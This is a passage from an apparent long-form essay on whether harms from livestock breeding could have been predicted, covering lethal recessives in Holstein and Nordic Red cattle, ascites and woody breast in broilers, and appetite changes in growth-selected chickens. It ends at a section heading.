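Geneticists found the mutation by looking for DNA sequences that were fairly common in a breed but that no living animal had inherited from both parents. By 2011 they had DNA data on more than 78,000 Holsteins, and a sequence of markers on chromosome 5 fit this pattern. *Bovine Exome Sequence Analysis and Targeted SNP Genotyping of Recessive Fertility Defects* reports that this method revealed five such regions across three dairy breeds, and that breed associations and insemination companies have reported carriers since August 2011. According to UC Davis,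 researchers identified the APAF1 mutation in less than 24 hours because they had already sequenced the genomes of Chief and a carrier son. Later tests of 246,773 Holsteins found 5,299 carriers and no animal with two copies, although random mating would have produced about 28.

Paul VanRaden, one of the geneticists involved, told Ag Proud that it was surprising to find such a mutation in a foundation bull after nobody had reported it for decades. People had probably blamed the abortions on the cows. If a breeder had run an early test by inseminating Chief's own daughters with his semen, half of the daughters would have been carriers and one embryo in eight would have died. But about half of inseminations fail anyway, so the breeder would have needed roughly 500 of them to have a good chance of noticing the extra losses.

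Insemination records offered a more practical test. When a son of Chief is mated to the daughter of another son, one embryo in 32 should inherit two copies. Comparing about 8,000 such inseminations with a much larger number of other matings would probably have shown the extra failures. That result would have justified a closer look, although it could not have proved that a single gene was responsible, because inbreeding also lowers fertility in other ways.

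Geneticists could have predicted this kind of harm, but no one had named it beforehand. Nobody could have told from Chief's pedigree that he carried this mutation. But geneticists knew that healthy animals can carry lethal recessives, and that when one bull's descendants mate with each other, some of the offspring can inherit two copies. In 1989, Shanks and Robinson had attributed embryo deaths in cattle to a different recessive defect.

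### A deletion that comes with more milk

Breeders of Nordic Red cattle could not remove one lethal mutation without losing some milk production. Kadri, Sahana and colleagues (2014), in *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production*, found that 13 percent of Danish, 23 percent of Swedish and 32 percent of Finnish Red cattle were missing a four-gene stretch from one copy of chromosome 12. Carriers have higher breeding values for milk, fat and protein, but embryos that inherit the deletion from both parents die.

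In the Finnish cattle, about 10 percent of random matings would pair two carriers, and 2.6 percent of all embryos would die as a result. Kadri and colleagues checked the effect in more than 3 million inseminations. When a carrier bull was mated to the daughter of another carrier bull, the failure rate by day 150 was about 5 percentage points higher than in matings that could not produce an embryo with two copies. They compared the excess failures with the expected number of two-copy embryos and estimated that 20 percent of those embryos had died by day 35 and 79 percent by day 150.

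The deletion affects whether a cow stays pregnant, but not how soon she comes back into heat. It therefore adds a second explanation, besides the shortage of energy after calving, for part of the antagonism between milk and fertility. It is still uncertain how much of the wider decline in fertility such lethal alleles caused. Kadri and colleagues calculated that a breed would need the equivalent of 7.5 lethal alleles at a frequency of 10 percent, or about 750 at 1 percent, to account for a quarter of the increase in failed inseminations.

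The high frequencies suggest that selection for milk spread the deletion. Another Nordic Red deletion, on chromosome 23, causes stillbirths but has no known benefit for production. Carriers of that deletion are less common, according to *A 0.5-Mbp deletion on bovine chromosome 23 is a strong candidate*. With only two deletions to compare, the difference could be due to chance. It is also uncertain whether the chromosome 12 deletion itself raises milk yield, since a separate variant nearby could be responsible. If so, recombination might eventually give breeders the extra milk without the deletion.

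*Balancing selection on a recessive lethal deletion with pleiotropic effects* describes a missing segment of DNA that affects two neighbouring genes in pigs and is carried by 10.8 percent of one population. Carriers seem to eat more and grow faster because the deletion damages a gene called BBS9. Foetuses with two copies of the deletion die in mid to late gestation and become mummified, apparently because the ​other gene, BMPER, is less active.

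Breeders of Nordic Reds had no reason to suspect that one deletion was both raising milk yield and killing embryos, so this side effect was unforeseen. Geneticists had linked the same region to both traits in Norwegian Reds before 2014, but they had not identified the deletion. Kadri and colleagues found it by following up markers that gave impossible results, such as calves that seemed not to match their parents. Most studies discard such markers as faulty, but these gave impossible results because part of the chromosome was missing. Kadri and colleagues then showed that looking for a lack of animals with two copies of the deletion would also have found it in all three populations.

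Once breeders can identify carriers, they can prevent these deaths and keep the extra milk by mating carrier bulls only to cows without the deletion. But half the calves from those matings will be carriers, so farmers will have to keep testing for as long as they keep the deletion in the breed.

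## Did anyone expect fast-growing chickens to die of heart failure?

Ascites, or water belly, is a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. In broilers it usually follows failure of the right side of the heart, which pumps blood through the lungs. Until about 1980, vets knew it mainly as a disease of chickens kept high in the mountains. By 1993 it was killing more than 1% of British broilers. Unlike the lethal deletions in Nordic Red cattle, which could be found only with DNA data, the chickens' fast growth could be measured by weighing them.

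### From fast growth to a flooded abdomen

A broiler chick weighs about 40 g at hatching and can weigh 4 kg eight weeks later. Huber (2024) reports in *Welfare in farm animals from an animal-centred point of view* that the heart's output rises over that time from 8 ml to 800 ml a minute. Output per kilogram hardly changes, but all of this blood passes through the lungs, so they must take a hundred times the flow.

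A bird's lungs are small and firm, and unlike a mammal's they do not expand and contract with each breath. The vet Julian, in *The Ascites Syndrome in Meat-Type Chickens*, describes their capillaries as a rigid network, so narrow that red blood cells must bend to get through. Wideman, Chapman and colleagues, in *An inadequate pulmonary vascular capacity and susceptibility to pulmonary arterial hypertension*, trace the disease to the lung vessels' limited capacity for blood. If these vessels cannot take all the blood the heart pumps, pressure in the lung arteries rises sharply.

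The right ventricle has a thin wall, which suits it to moving a lot of blood at low pressure. The wall thickens under higher pressure. The valve that should stop blood from flowing backwards is a flap of the same muscle, so it thickens too and starts to leak. Blood then backs up into the liver, and plasma seeps out into the abdomen. The fluid squeezes the air sacs used for breathing until the bird suffocates.

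The process also reinforces itself. *Broiler ascites* (Huchzermeyer, 2012) explains that low oxygen makes the lung arteries contract and the body produce more red blood cells. The heart must then push thicker blood through narrower vessels. Red cells make up 18 to 30 percent of the blood in normal broilers and 35 to 60 percent in birds with ascites.

Anything that increases the demand for oxygen or reduces the supply can start the process. Cold increases demand, and according to the Merck Veterinary Manual's *Ascites syndrome in poultry*, even a brief chill in the first three weeks of life markedly raises the risk. Altitude reduces supply, so that a breath at 2,000 m contains about as much oxygen as a breath at sea level of air with 16 percent oxygen instead of 20.9. Julian notes that Leghorns can still fully oxygenate their blood at 16 percent, while fast-growing broilers may be unable to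 even at 20.

Sudden death syndrome, or "flip-over", is a separate disorder. A broiler in good condition flaps its wings, falls on its back and dies within a minute or so. The usual explanation is that the heart's ventricles quiver instead of beating, which stops the circulation. *Rapid growth problems* (1998) ranks sudden death syndrome and ascites as the most important heart and circulation diseases of broilers. Vets can confuse the two because some birds with high pressure in the lung arteries die suddenly from fluid in the lungs before much fluid has collected in the abdomen.

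### Down from the Andes

By 1961, researchers knew that chickens could inherit the ability to survive at altitude. Smith and Abbot raised White Leghorn chicks at 3,093 m, where 80 percent died, and bred from the survivors. Within six generations, mortality fell to 25 percent. *Broiler pulmonary hypertension syndrome. III. Commercial broiler strains differ in their susceptibility* (Huchzermeyer, De Ruyck and Van Ark, 1988) cites this experiment and later work from Peru. In 1970, Pizarro and colleagues reported that broilers were more susceptible to altitude disease than laying breeds, while village fowl were completely resistant. By 1974, another Peruvian group had described high blood pressure in the lungs and right heart failure in broilers.

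*Congestive heart failure in broilers, resembling toxic heart degeneration* (Lohr, 1975) may describe an early case, far from the Andes, of heart failure caused by fast growth. Between November 1972 and February 1973, broilers on New Zealand's North Island suffered severe outbreaks of heart failure, with fluid in the abdomen (ascites). Lohr compared the disease with several forms of poisoning. Poisoning may have been the cause, since the outbreaks came in summer and ascites from fast growth is more common in the cold.

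Rauw and colleagues say ascites began appearing at low altitude in about 1980. In 1986, Julian and Wilson reported enlarged right ventricles in broilers with ascites at sea level. Vets still had trouble recognising the disease in the lowlands because they associated it with high altitude. According to Huchzermeyer, its spread down to sea level led to proposals that infections, toxins or metabolic disorders caused it. One group suspected a combination of a drug and too much salt.

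Olkowski, Kumor and Classen (1996), in *Changing epidemiology of ascites in broiler chickens*, found that condemnations for ascites at Canadian slaughter plants increased nearly sixfold between 1986 and 1994. Inspectors may have become better at spotting it, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase. *UK survey of broiler ascites and sudden death syndromes in 1993* (1998) put deaths from ascites at 0.7 percent of birds in 1991, 0.9 percent in 1992 and 1.4 percent in 1993. Sudden death syndrome killed another 0.8 percent in 1993, and the two together cost the British industry £24 million that year.

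### What a reader could have worked out in 1970

The Peruvian comparison was a warning. The more strongly breeders had selected a type of chicken for growth, the worse it coped with thin air. A heart fails when oxygen demand exceeds supply, which can happen because supply falls or because demand rises.

Someone in 1970 who expected growth rates to keep rising could have used a rough calculation to predict heart failure at sea level within a few decades. Air at 2,000 m supplies 21 percent less oxygen than air at sea level, so a chicken at sea level would have the same ratio of oxygen demand to supply as one at 2,000 m if its demand rose by 27 percent. Rauw and colleagues give the daily gain of Dutch broilers as 26 g in 1970 and 33 g in 1980, an increase of 27 percent. The exact match is a coincidence, because a bird also uses oxygen to stay alive, and later broilers turned feed into flesh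 more efficiently.

No known publication from before 1980 predicted that fast-growing chickens would die of heart failure. The closest is a 1973 Peruvian paper in which Velasco examined the correlation between deaths from altitude disease and body weight at five weeks, and connected growth with the disease only for birds at altitude. Of the 6,331 broilers that Velasco studied at 3,320 m, 12.4 percent of males and 3.7 percent of females developed ascites. Males grow faster, so this difference is consistent with a link between growth and the disease, but Huchzermeyer and colleagues later found no difference between the sexes.

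Lung measurements came too late to help anyone predict the heart failure. Between 1987 and 1990, Vidyadaran and colleagues compared domestic fowl with their wild ancestor, the red jungle fowl, and found that the wild bird's lungs can pass about 25 percent more oxygen into the blood. Lung size alone would also have been a poor predictor, because fast-growing turkeys have smaller lungs for their size than slow-growing ones, yet rarely get this form of ascites. Huchzermeyer suggests that chickens inherited a weak breathing response to low oxygen from the jungle fowl, a tropical bird that never had to fly or run for long, whereas the turkey's ancestors had to cope with cold winters.

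### A correlation that changes sign

To estimate the genetic correlation between growth and heart failure, breeders would have needed records of sick birds, but lowland flocks had almost no sick birds before 1980. Even after sick birds became common, the correlation was hard to interpret.

De Greef (2001), in *Disease-induced variability of genetic correlations*, tested 2,788 chickens in the cold and expected the more productive families to have more ascites. The genetic correlation between productivity and ascites was −0.26, which suggested that they had less. Among only the undiseased birds, which presumably varied only in milder signs, the correlation was +0.29.

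The reason is that sick birds stop growing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that healthy birds reach 2,600 g in one family and 2,400 g in another, and that a bird with ascites ends up 1,200 g lighter. If 30 percent of the first family and 10 percent of the second fall ill, the families average 2,240 g and 2,280 g. The family with more potential for growth appears to grow more slowly, and ascites appears to go with poor growth. *Genetics of ascites resistance and tolerance in chicken* also reports that the correlation between ascites and body weight depended on whether the data included sick birds.

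Avigdor Cahaner, a geneticist at the Hebrew University, argued in The Poultry Site's *Relevance of Rapid Growth in Broilers to Management and Genetic Aspects* (2012) that susceptibility to ascites has no genetic correlation with growth. Under very harsh conditions, 31 percent of fast-growing broilers developed ascites in a 2002 trial and 47 percent in a 2006 trial, but so did 32 percent of a slow-growing line that dated from 1986. The birds that later fell ill had grown no faster than the rest up to day 19, before the harsh conditions began.

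Yet in *Genotype-by-environment interaction with broiler genotypes differing in growth rate*, Cahaner, with Deeb and Shlosberg, had found more ascites in families with more potential for growth. The severity of the test may explain the conflict. In a moderately cold barn, a susceptible bird falls ill only if it also grows fast, so ascites is more common in fast-growing birds. In a harsh enough test, every susceptible bird falls ill, however fast it grows.

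Conditions on farms are closer to those in the moderate test, so growth rate still affects how many birds die. The slow-growing line is also a weak control, because it came from commercial broilers at a time when ascites was already spreading. The 1957 chickens in Havenstein's trial had no cases of ascites.

Still, heavy birds are not always susceptible to ascites. In the winter of 1984, Huchzermeyer and colleagues raised 440 chicks from each of four commercial strains at an altitude of 1,350 m. Two strains had ascites rates of 10 and 12 percent, and the other two were below 5 percent. The heaviest strain, at 2,479 g compared with about 2,330 g for the others, had the lowest rate.

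Blood oxygen is a cleaner measure because breeders can record it in healthy birds. Navarro, Visscher and colleagues analysed four lines from the breeding company Aviagen in *Genetic parameters for blood oxygen saturation, body weight and breast conformation* (2006). The heritability of blood oxygen was 0.12 to 0.21, and its genetic correlation with body weight was between −0.02 and −0.17. For one of the lines with a correlation of −0.17, the correlated-response formula predicts that selecting for weight, at an intensity of 1, would lower blood oxygen by about 0.3 percentage points per generation. One generation of equally intense selection for blood oxygen would raise it by 1.4 points, enough to offset four generations of selection for weight.

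A forecast of 0.3 points per generation would not have alarmed anyone. The formula describes a steady change and doesn't include the point at which a heart valve starts to leak. A breeder had to know how the heart and lungs work to foresee that danger.

### Breeding for oxygen

Farmers could prevent most cases by slowing growth. They fed mash instead of pellets, rationed feed or kept the birds in darkness for more hours, since birds eat less in the dark. Warmth worked better in a high-altitude trial described by The Poultry Site. In a cold house, 44 percent of males on full feed died of ascites, compared with about 26 percent of those on restricted feed. In a warm house, only 13 percent of males on full feed died. But heating costs money, and slowing growth undoes some of what the breeders had selected for.

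Selection offered a lasting remedy because ascites is heritable, with estimates ranging from 0.11 to 0.44. In *Direct and maternal genetic effects for ascites-related traits in broilers*, Pakdel, van Arendonk and colleagues (2002) estimated heritabilities of about 0.45 for heart measurements in more than 4,000 birds kept in the cold. Three experiments showed that resistance can change quickly.

| How researchers triggered ascites | Rounds of selection | Birds with ascites |
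|---|---|---|
| Surgery to block the artery to one lung | 2 | 31% before selection, 4% after (males in the cold) |
| A low-pressure chamber simulating 2,900 m | 10 | 90% in the susceptible line, 20% in the resistant line |
| Other harsh conditions | 3 | 95% in the susceptible line, 5% in the resistant line |

In South Africa, breeders raised chicks at altitudes above 1,600 m on full feed and bred from the survivors. Huchzermeyer reports that the resistant stock went on sale there and seemed to grow as well as before.

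Breeders cannot judge a bird's normal growth while making it ill to test its susceptibility, so companies needed a warning sign they could measure in ordinary barns. Aviagen chose blood oxygen, which staff measure by clipping a sensor to the wing and shining light through it, as hospitals do with a patient's finger. Aviagen's *Ross Tech Note Ascites*, from December 2009, describes removing birds and families with below-average readings and charts a rise in blood oxygen since 1991. Navarro and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company, found that the lowest readings had risen fastest, as expected from culling the worst birds. Neither source had a control strain for comparison, so better ventilation may have contributed to the rise.

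By 2009, Aviagen considered special lighting to prevent ascites unnecessary for its birds at low altitude, because the lighting could reduce growth and breast meat. Julian had thought that some broilers might have reached the limit of blood flow through their lungs, and might need more lung capacity to grow faster. Broilers' growth rates did keep rising, perhaps because selection on blood oxygen had given them that capacity.

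### How common is it now?

Recent figures are scarce. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *Broiler Ascites Syndrome as a Potential Spontaneous Animal Model* that incidence is rising, but give no rate there. In 2024 Huber was still citing a worldwide figure of 4.7 percent from 2003. Huber also cites a 2016 estimate that ascites affects 1.8 to 2.4 million British broilers a year. That is about 0.2 percent of the roughly 1 billion raised, far below the 1993 figure of 1.4 percent, though the estimate may leave out birds that died on the farm.

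Ascites remains common where breeders have not selected against it. *Association between early growth-related traits and ascites induced in broiler sire lines* describes the disease as under control in commercial strains but still very common in two local lines. High altitude remains dangerous for commercial birds. In *Susceptibility to hypobaric hypoxia in a commercial strain of broiler chickens*, Colombian researchers kept Cobb 500 broilers at 2,638 m, and 35 percent of the males and 54 percent of the females died within 42 days.

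### The verdict

The published evidence was enough to predict ascites at low altitude, but nobody predicted it explicitly. By 1974, the literature contained the mechanism, a ranking of breeds and proof that chickens could inherit resistance, and growth records showed that broilers were growing faster and faster. Much of this work appeared in Spanish in the bulletins of a Peruvian institute, which may be why nobody in the lowland industry combined the findings.

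Heart failure deaths in fast-growing chickens became known during the 1980s, and for a time farmers accepted them. They could have avoided most of the deaths by letting the birds grow more slowly, but fast growth was usually worth more than the birds they lost. Breeders began to address the problem within about a decade.

Sudden death syndrome is better classed as unforeseen. The altitude reports described hearts that failed slowly under pressure and gave no reason to expect that an apparently healthy bird's heart would lose its rhythm.

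## Was breast muscle disease in broilers a surprise?

After 1978, broilers' breast muscles became much larger relative to their bodies. Around 2010, Finnish slaughterhouses began finding many breast fillets that were pale and abnormally hard. Farmers had noticed no specific signs of illness in the birds, so at first nobody knew whether the muscle had hardened before or after death.

### Hard fillets and white stripes

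Sihvo, Immonen and Puolanne (2014) gave the first scientific description of the disease, now known as woody breast or wooden breast, in *Myodegeneration with fibrosis and regeneration in the pectoralis major muscle of broilers*. They examined ten muscles from Finnish broilers aged five to six weeks and showed that the damage had happened while the birds were alive. An affected muscle is firm and bulging, often with a layer of clear fluid on its surface. A microscope shows some fibres dying, others regrowing, and scar tissue filling the gaps.

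*Pathology of Wooden Breast Myopathy in Broiler Chickens* (Sihvo, 2019) reports that the damage starts in one spot, at two weeks of age or later, and usually spreads through the whole muscle. Old and new damage lie side by side, which rules out a single injury as the cause.

White striping is a related disorder in which lines of fat run along the muscle fibres. *Pathological changes associated with white striping in broiler breast muscles* describes dying fibres, inflammation and scarring in moderately and severely striped fillets. People had seen the stripes in older hens and turkeys before several papers described them in broilers in 2012. In 2015, researchers first recognised a third disorder, spaghetti meat, in which the muscle fibres separate.

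Reported rates of woody breast vary greatly, partly because researchers count different things. Hoque, Owens and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Muscle Fiber Growth and the Emergence of Muscle Myopathies*, cite a Canadian survey of more than 9,000 fillets, in which 70.5 percent had moderate woody breast and 11.8 percent had severe cases. White striping, mostly mild, affected 96 percent. Huber cites woody breast rates of 61.9 percent in a Chinese study and 15.7 percent among 54,000 Lithuanian broilers.

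Mild cases hardly affect the meat, but processors downgrade or discard meat from severe cases. Hoque and colleagues conservatively estimate that these disorders cost the American industry more than $200 million a year. The birds may suffer too. *Increased Expression of Lipid Metabolism Genes in Early Stages of Wooden Breast* cites evidence that affected chickens have more trouble walking and moving their wings, and die more often.

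### Thick fibres and too little blood

A chicken has nearly all its muscle fibres when it hatches, so its breast grows mainly because the fibres get thicker. In modern broilers, the fibres can grow from about 18 to 46 micrometres across in six weeks. Almost all are fast "white" fibres, which have few capillaries and get most of their energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen. They still need blood to bring some oxygen and carry away the lactic acid they produce.

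In *Skeletal muscle fibre growth and growth associated myopathy*, MacRae, Mahon and colleagues (2006) measured breast muscle fibres at 25 weeks. The fibres averaged 65.9 micrometres across in broilers and 38.1 in laying hens, so the broiler fibres were 1.7 times as thick. If every gram of muscle uses oxygen at the same rate, the drop in oxygen from the surface of a fibre to its centre increases with the square of the diameter. The drop would therefore be three times as large in the broilers, even with the same blood supply around each fibre.

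According to the leading explanation, some fibres then run short of oxygen and die. Muscle stem cells repair part of the damage, but when they cannot keep up, fat and collagen (the main protein in scar tissue) replace the muscle. In one trial, affected breasts contained four times as much insoluble collagen as healthy ones at 57 days.

Sihvo found relatively few small blood vessels in muscle that developed woody breast, but could not tell whether those birds had started with fewer vessels or lost some before the damage began. Huber notes that affected birds also have less oxygen and more carbon dioxide in their blood, and attributes this to the same limited heart and lung capacity that leads to ascites.

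Researchers still disagree about what happens first. The study of lipid metabolism genes cites evidence that veins become inflamed and fat collects around them in the first week of life, before other signs appear, and likens the disease to metabolic syndrome in humans. Sihvo considers the role of vein inflammation disputable. *Wooden breast myopathy is characterized by satellite cell dysfunction and syndecan-4 shedding* focuses on failing stem cells, while *Injury and Fibrosis at the Myoaponeurotic Junction of Pectoralis Major* (Kawasaki, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2025) examines injuries where the muscle joins its sheet of tendon. A simple dietary shortage is unlikely to be the cause, because lowering selenium in the feed did not make woody breast more common and extra vitamin E did not prevent white striping.

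### The dispute over heritability

The breeding company Aviagen has published the most data on the genetics of these disorders. In *The genetic basis of pectoralis major myopathies in modern broiler chicken lines* (Bailey, Watson and colleagues, 2015), a team mostly from Aviagen analysed more than 40,000 carcasses from each of two lines. They found that woody breast had low heritability and almost no genetic correlation with body weight or breast yield (the share of the bird's weight that is breast meat). They concluded that environment mattered more than genes and that selection for breast yield was not the main cause.

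Later estimates were mostly higher. *Genetic parameters of white striping in relation to body weight* (Alnahhas, Berri and colleagues, 2016) studied two experimental lines selected for meat acidity. *Genetic basis and identification of candidate genes for wooden breast* (Lake, Dekkers and Abasht, 2021) studied 1,193 crossbred commercial broilers. Aviagen's second analysis, *Characterising the Influence of Genetics on Breast Muscle Myopathies in Broiler Chickens* (Bailey, Souza and Avendano, 2020), again found a low heritability for woody breast, but a much higher genetic correlation with breast yield.

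| Study | Heritability of woody breast | Heritability of white striping | Genetic correlation of woody breast with breast yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, 2015, high-yield line | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| The same study, moderate-yield line | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Alnahhas and colleagues, 2016 | not studied | 0.65 | not studied |
| Bailey and colleagues, 2020 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
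| Lake and colleagues, 2021 | 0.49 | 0.50 | not studied |

Lake and colleagues also linked woody breast to 28 regions of the genome, most of them on one stretch of chromosome 5. The nine most important segments together explained only about 17 percent of the genetic variance, so many other genes must contribute. Breeders therefore cannot eliminate woody breast by testing for a single gene, as they could with the stress deaths in pigs caused by the halothane gene.

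Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the disease. Lake and colleagues counted very mild signs and found them in 79 percent of their birds. In Aviagen's two lines, only 3.19 and 0.16 percent of birds had woody breast, and differences between families are hard to detect when almost every bird scores zero.

### How selection can cause a disease with low heritability

Geneticists often treat such a disease as having an underlying liability, the sum of everything, inherited or not, that pushes a bird towards it. A bird falls ill when its liability passes a threshold. Dempster and Lerner, the same Lerner who warned about fitness, published a formula in 1950 that connects the heritability of liability to the heritability of the visible disease:

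h²(disease) = h²(liability) × z² / [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of birds with the disease and z is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold. The table follows a made-up flock in which liability has a heritability of 0.5. Selection raises the average liability by one standard deviation every ten years, and the environment does not change.

| Year | Average liability, in standard deviations below the threshold | Birds with the disease | Heritability of the disease |
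|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | less than 0.001 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.22 |

Selection alone causes the whole increase in this flock. Yet a geneticist who measured heritability in year 20 would get 0.07, the same as Aviagen's 2020 estimate, and might wrongly conclude that environment explains 93 percent of the disease. Heritability describes only the differences between birds in one flock at one time, so it does not measure how much selection has changed the flock's average. The example also shows how a disease can seem to appear suddenly after decades of steady selection. Feed Strategy's *Breast meat myopathies decline as new strategies emerge* reports Aviagen's view that these disorders may have existed before 2010 without processing plants recognising them.

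For the high-yield line in the 2015 study, the formula converts a heritability of 0.10 for the disease to nearly 0.6 for liability, close to the estimate by Lake and colleagues. The conversion is rough because it treats a three-point score as a yes-or-no trait. For the moderate-yield line, where the disease was extremely rare, it gives a heritability above 1, which is impossible.

The difference between those two lines is better evidence about selection than either heritability. Breast meat made up 29.4 percent of body weight in the high-yield line and 21.7 percent in the other, and woody breast was 20 times as common in the high-yield line. Both lines hatched in the same hatchery and were managed the same way. Their carcasses weighed nearly the same, but the high-yield birds were a week older at slaughter, which may explain part of the gap. *Impact of sample size of birds processed per pen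 in research settings* (2026) lists one feeding trial in which 16 percent of males of one strain had some woody breast at 33 days, and another in which 43 percent of males of the same strain had it at 46 days.

Low heritability therefore does not rule out selection as a cause. A genetic correlation of zero between yield and liability would be stronger evidence against it, but the 2020 correlation was 0.41. With that value, heritabilities of 0.40 for yield and 0.5 for liability, and a selection intensity of 1, the correlated-response formula predicts that liability will rise by 0.18 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, eleven generations would move the average two standard deviations closer to the threshold.

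The near-zero correlation in the 2015 high-yield line is harder to explain. Past selection may have left nearly all the birds with the alleles that raise both yield and liability, so those alleles no longer contributed to the correlation.

### How close the early warnings came

Vets already knew of another disease in which selection for muscle had led to a shortage of blood. In deep pectoral myopathy, or green muscle disease, the small muscle that lifts the wing swells during hard flapping. The tight sheath around it leaves too little room, so pressure cuts off the blood and the muscle dies. Researchers first recognised the disease in turkeys and had reported it in broilers by 1980. Siller's 1985 paper on it was subtitled "a penalty for successful selection for muscle growth".

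Rauw and colleagues report that Henckel found surprisingly few slow, oxygen-using fibres in chicken muscles and suggested that selection for growth had favoured fast ones. Henckel warned in 1992 that commercial chickens might therefore be very sensitive to stress, like the pigs that produced pale, soft, watery meat. Henckel was right to worry about the fibres, but woody breast is a different defect. The meat is hard and usually less acidic than normal, whereas the pigs' meat was more acidic.

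In 1999, Dransfield and Sosnicki linked faster growth to thicker muscle fibres, a higher proportion of fast fibres and abnormal muscle structure. They expected paler, tougher meat that held less water, largely because of changes after slaughter. Processors could have read this as a warning about meat quality, but the paper did not describe a disease that scars the muscle of living birds.

Soike and Bergmann had come closer in 1998. Sihvo reports that they found more degenerating fibres in meat chickens than in laying chickens, even in breast muscles that looked normal. They also speculated that muscle disease was so common in fast-growing broilers because thick fibres were too far from their blood vessels. In *A comparison of skeletal muscle fibre growth in broiler and layer chickens*, Cooke, Gilpin and colleagues cite a similar warning from Mitchell in 1999 that selection may have increased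 muscle disease in broilers and turkeys. By 2006, MacRae and colleagues had suggested that selection might have pushed fibres to the largest size at which they could function, and had pointed to an inadequate capillary supply.

### Breeding against woody breast

Aviagen says it changed its breeding goals in 2012 to reduce these disorders. Its staff feel the breast of every bird considered for selection and examine the carcasses of that bird's siblings. A change in the breeding stock takes about four years to reach commercial farms.

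In the 2020 paper, the company compared its current Ross 708 broiler with birds carrying two more years of genetic improvement. Among 440 birds of each kind, woody breast was 18.4 percent less common in the newer birds, which also had slightly more breast meat. The parents of the two groups lived on different farms, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Still, the drop was large for a trait with a heritability of 0.07.

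Industry reports are consistent with that rate. In CPIF's *Woody breast syndrome is declining but still in need of answers*, the research head of the American producer Perdue Farms says breeders promise a 10 percent reduction each year, "and that's about what we see". Ten years at that pace would remove about two-thirds of cases. Casey Owens, a poultry scientist at the University of Arkansas, told Feed Strategy that woody breast rates reached 20 percent in some plants that process large birds and were below 10 percent in others. These figures are hard to check because inspectors score fillets by eye and touch, and standards vary between plants.

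Sources from 2026 still describe breast muscle disease as a problem. Hoque and colleagues say that its prevalence is increasing, though they give no comparable figures over time. In February, the organisers of the webinar *Poultry Myopathies* (2026) said that woody and spaghetti breast continued to challenge the industry. Sandoval Escobar's August dissertation at Auburn University, *Effects of genetic strain and nutrition on muscle satellite cell function* (2026), ranks woody breast among the most significant muscle disorders of commercial broilers.

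Rising slaughter weights may be offsetting some of the genetic progress. Aviagen says the risk is higher in birds over 3 kg, which is now the average weight at slaughter in the United States. CoBank's *U.S. Chicken Doubles Down on Value-Add to Meet Demand* reports that birds in the "jumbo" class, averaging more than 4.2 kg, rose from 10 percent of American broilers in 2010 to 29 percent in 2025.

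Farmers can reduce the disease by slaughtering birds earlier or slowing their growth. Aviagen recommends cutting lysine, an amino acid needed for muscle growth, to 85 percent of the usual amount between days 15 and 32. But lighter birds yield less meat, and Owens says companies are reluctant to switch to less efficient feeding.

### The verdict

Woody breast and white striping could have been predicted from published research, although the conditions had not been named. By 1998, studies had reported thick muscle fibres, their distance from the blood supply, and early signs of degeneration in broiler breasts that looked normal. Breeders were still selecting for larger breasts, so a competent reader could have predicted more muscle damage.

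Mitchell and MacRae's group came close to predicting the harm when they warned of more muscle disease in broilers. But no known publication from before 2010 predicted hard, scarred fillets or fatty stripes, or suggested that either would affect a large share of birds.

Breeders responded quickly once the disease was obvious, within about two years according to Aviagen. But they have kept selecting for breast yield, and American producers have raised more of the very heavy birds that are most at risk. So the industry has partly accepted the harm while trying to reduce it.

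## Did breeders expect behaviour to change?

Breeders can weigh a broiler's breast or feel it for hardness in seconds, but recording how an animal behaves takes much longer. *Improving Animal Welfare Through Genetic Selection* (2016), a collection of papers edited by Wendy Rauw, notes that breeding goals for most farm species now include traits such as health, fertility and longevity, but rarely behaviour. Without records of behaviour, breeders cannot use the correlated-response formula to predict how it will change.

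One obstacle is the time it takes to record behaviour. For one paper in the collection, researchers filmed sows for six hours from the start of giving birth. Even the Brazilian study's 27,031 cows gave only a rough estimate of the genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility. Filming that many sows for six hours each would produce about 162,000 hours of video, which would take one person about 90 working years to watch.

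Another obstacle is that an animal's behaviour affects its companions. Some laying hens peck at their cage mates and pull out their feathers, yet may still lay well themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that hens live four to a cage and breeders select the best layers. Each generation of selection adds five eggs a year through a hen's own genes, but the same genes reduce the output of each of her three cage mates by two. In the next generation, every hen gains five eggs from her own genes and loses six because of her cage mates, so the flock lays fewer eggs than before.

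The usual formula misses this loss because it appears in other birds' records. If breeders house hens singly to count their eggs, the loss appears in no record. In the same collection, Muir and two colleagues argue that breeders can improve both production and welfare if they also select on the performance of whole groups, such as all the hens in a cage.

### How selection for growth changed appetite

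The best-studied behavioural change in meat chickens is in how much they eat. According to Rauw and colleagues, most of the inherited variation in weight gain is associated with differences in feed intake. A breeder who picks the heaviest young birds is therefore largely picking the biggest eaters.

Researchers in Virginia bred one line of chickens for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. After 25 generations, the heavy birds weighed more than five times as much as the light ones. In *Genetic selection for growth rate alters hypothalamic satiety mechanisms in chickens* (1983), Burkhart, Cherry and colleagues describe damaging a part of the brain that helps to stop an animal eating when it has had enough. Adult birds from the light line then overate and became obese, as expected. Birds from the heavy line ate no more than before and gained no extra weight. The researchers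 concluded that selection for weight had already weakened this mechanism, so destroying it made little difference.

Barbato found a similar result in a 1983 dissertation, *Genetic analyses of food consumption in growth selected lines of chickens*, by force-feeding young chicks until the crop, a pouch in the throat that stores food, was full. On the first day, light-line chicks took two and a half times as much feed as they ate by choice, while heavy-line chicks could take no more than they already ate.

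| At three weeks | Weight, eating freely | Weight, force-fed | Extra feed taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy line | 185 g | 199 g | 10% |
| Light line | 89 g | 137 g | 23% |

The heavy chicks were already eating until their guts were nearly full, while the light chicks could digest and grow on much more than they chose to eat. Force-feeding reduced the gap between the lines from 96 g to 62 g, so appetite seems to explain a good part of the difference in growth at that age.

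Neither experiment included an unselected control line, so some of the contrast may come from unusually small appetites in the light line. But Barbato also cited an experiment in which an amino acid placed in the crop changed how much White Leghorns ate but had no effect on a commercial broiler strain, which suggests the change was not limited to the Virginia birds.

### The hungry parents

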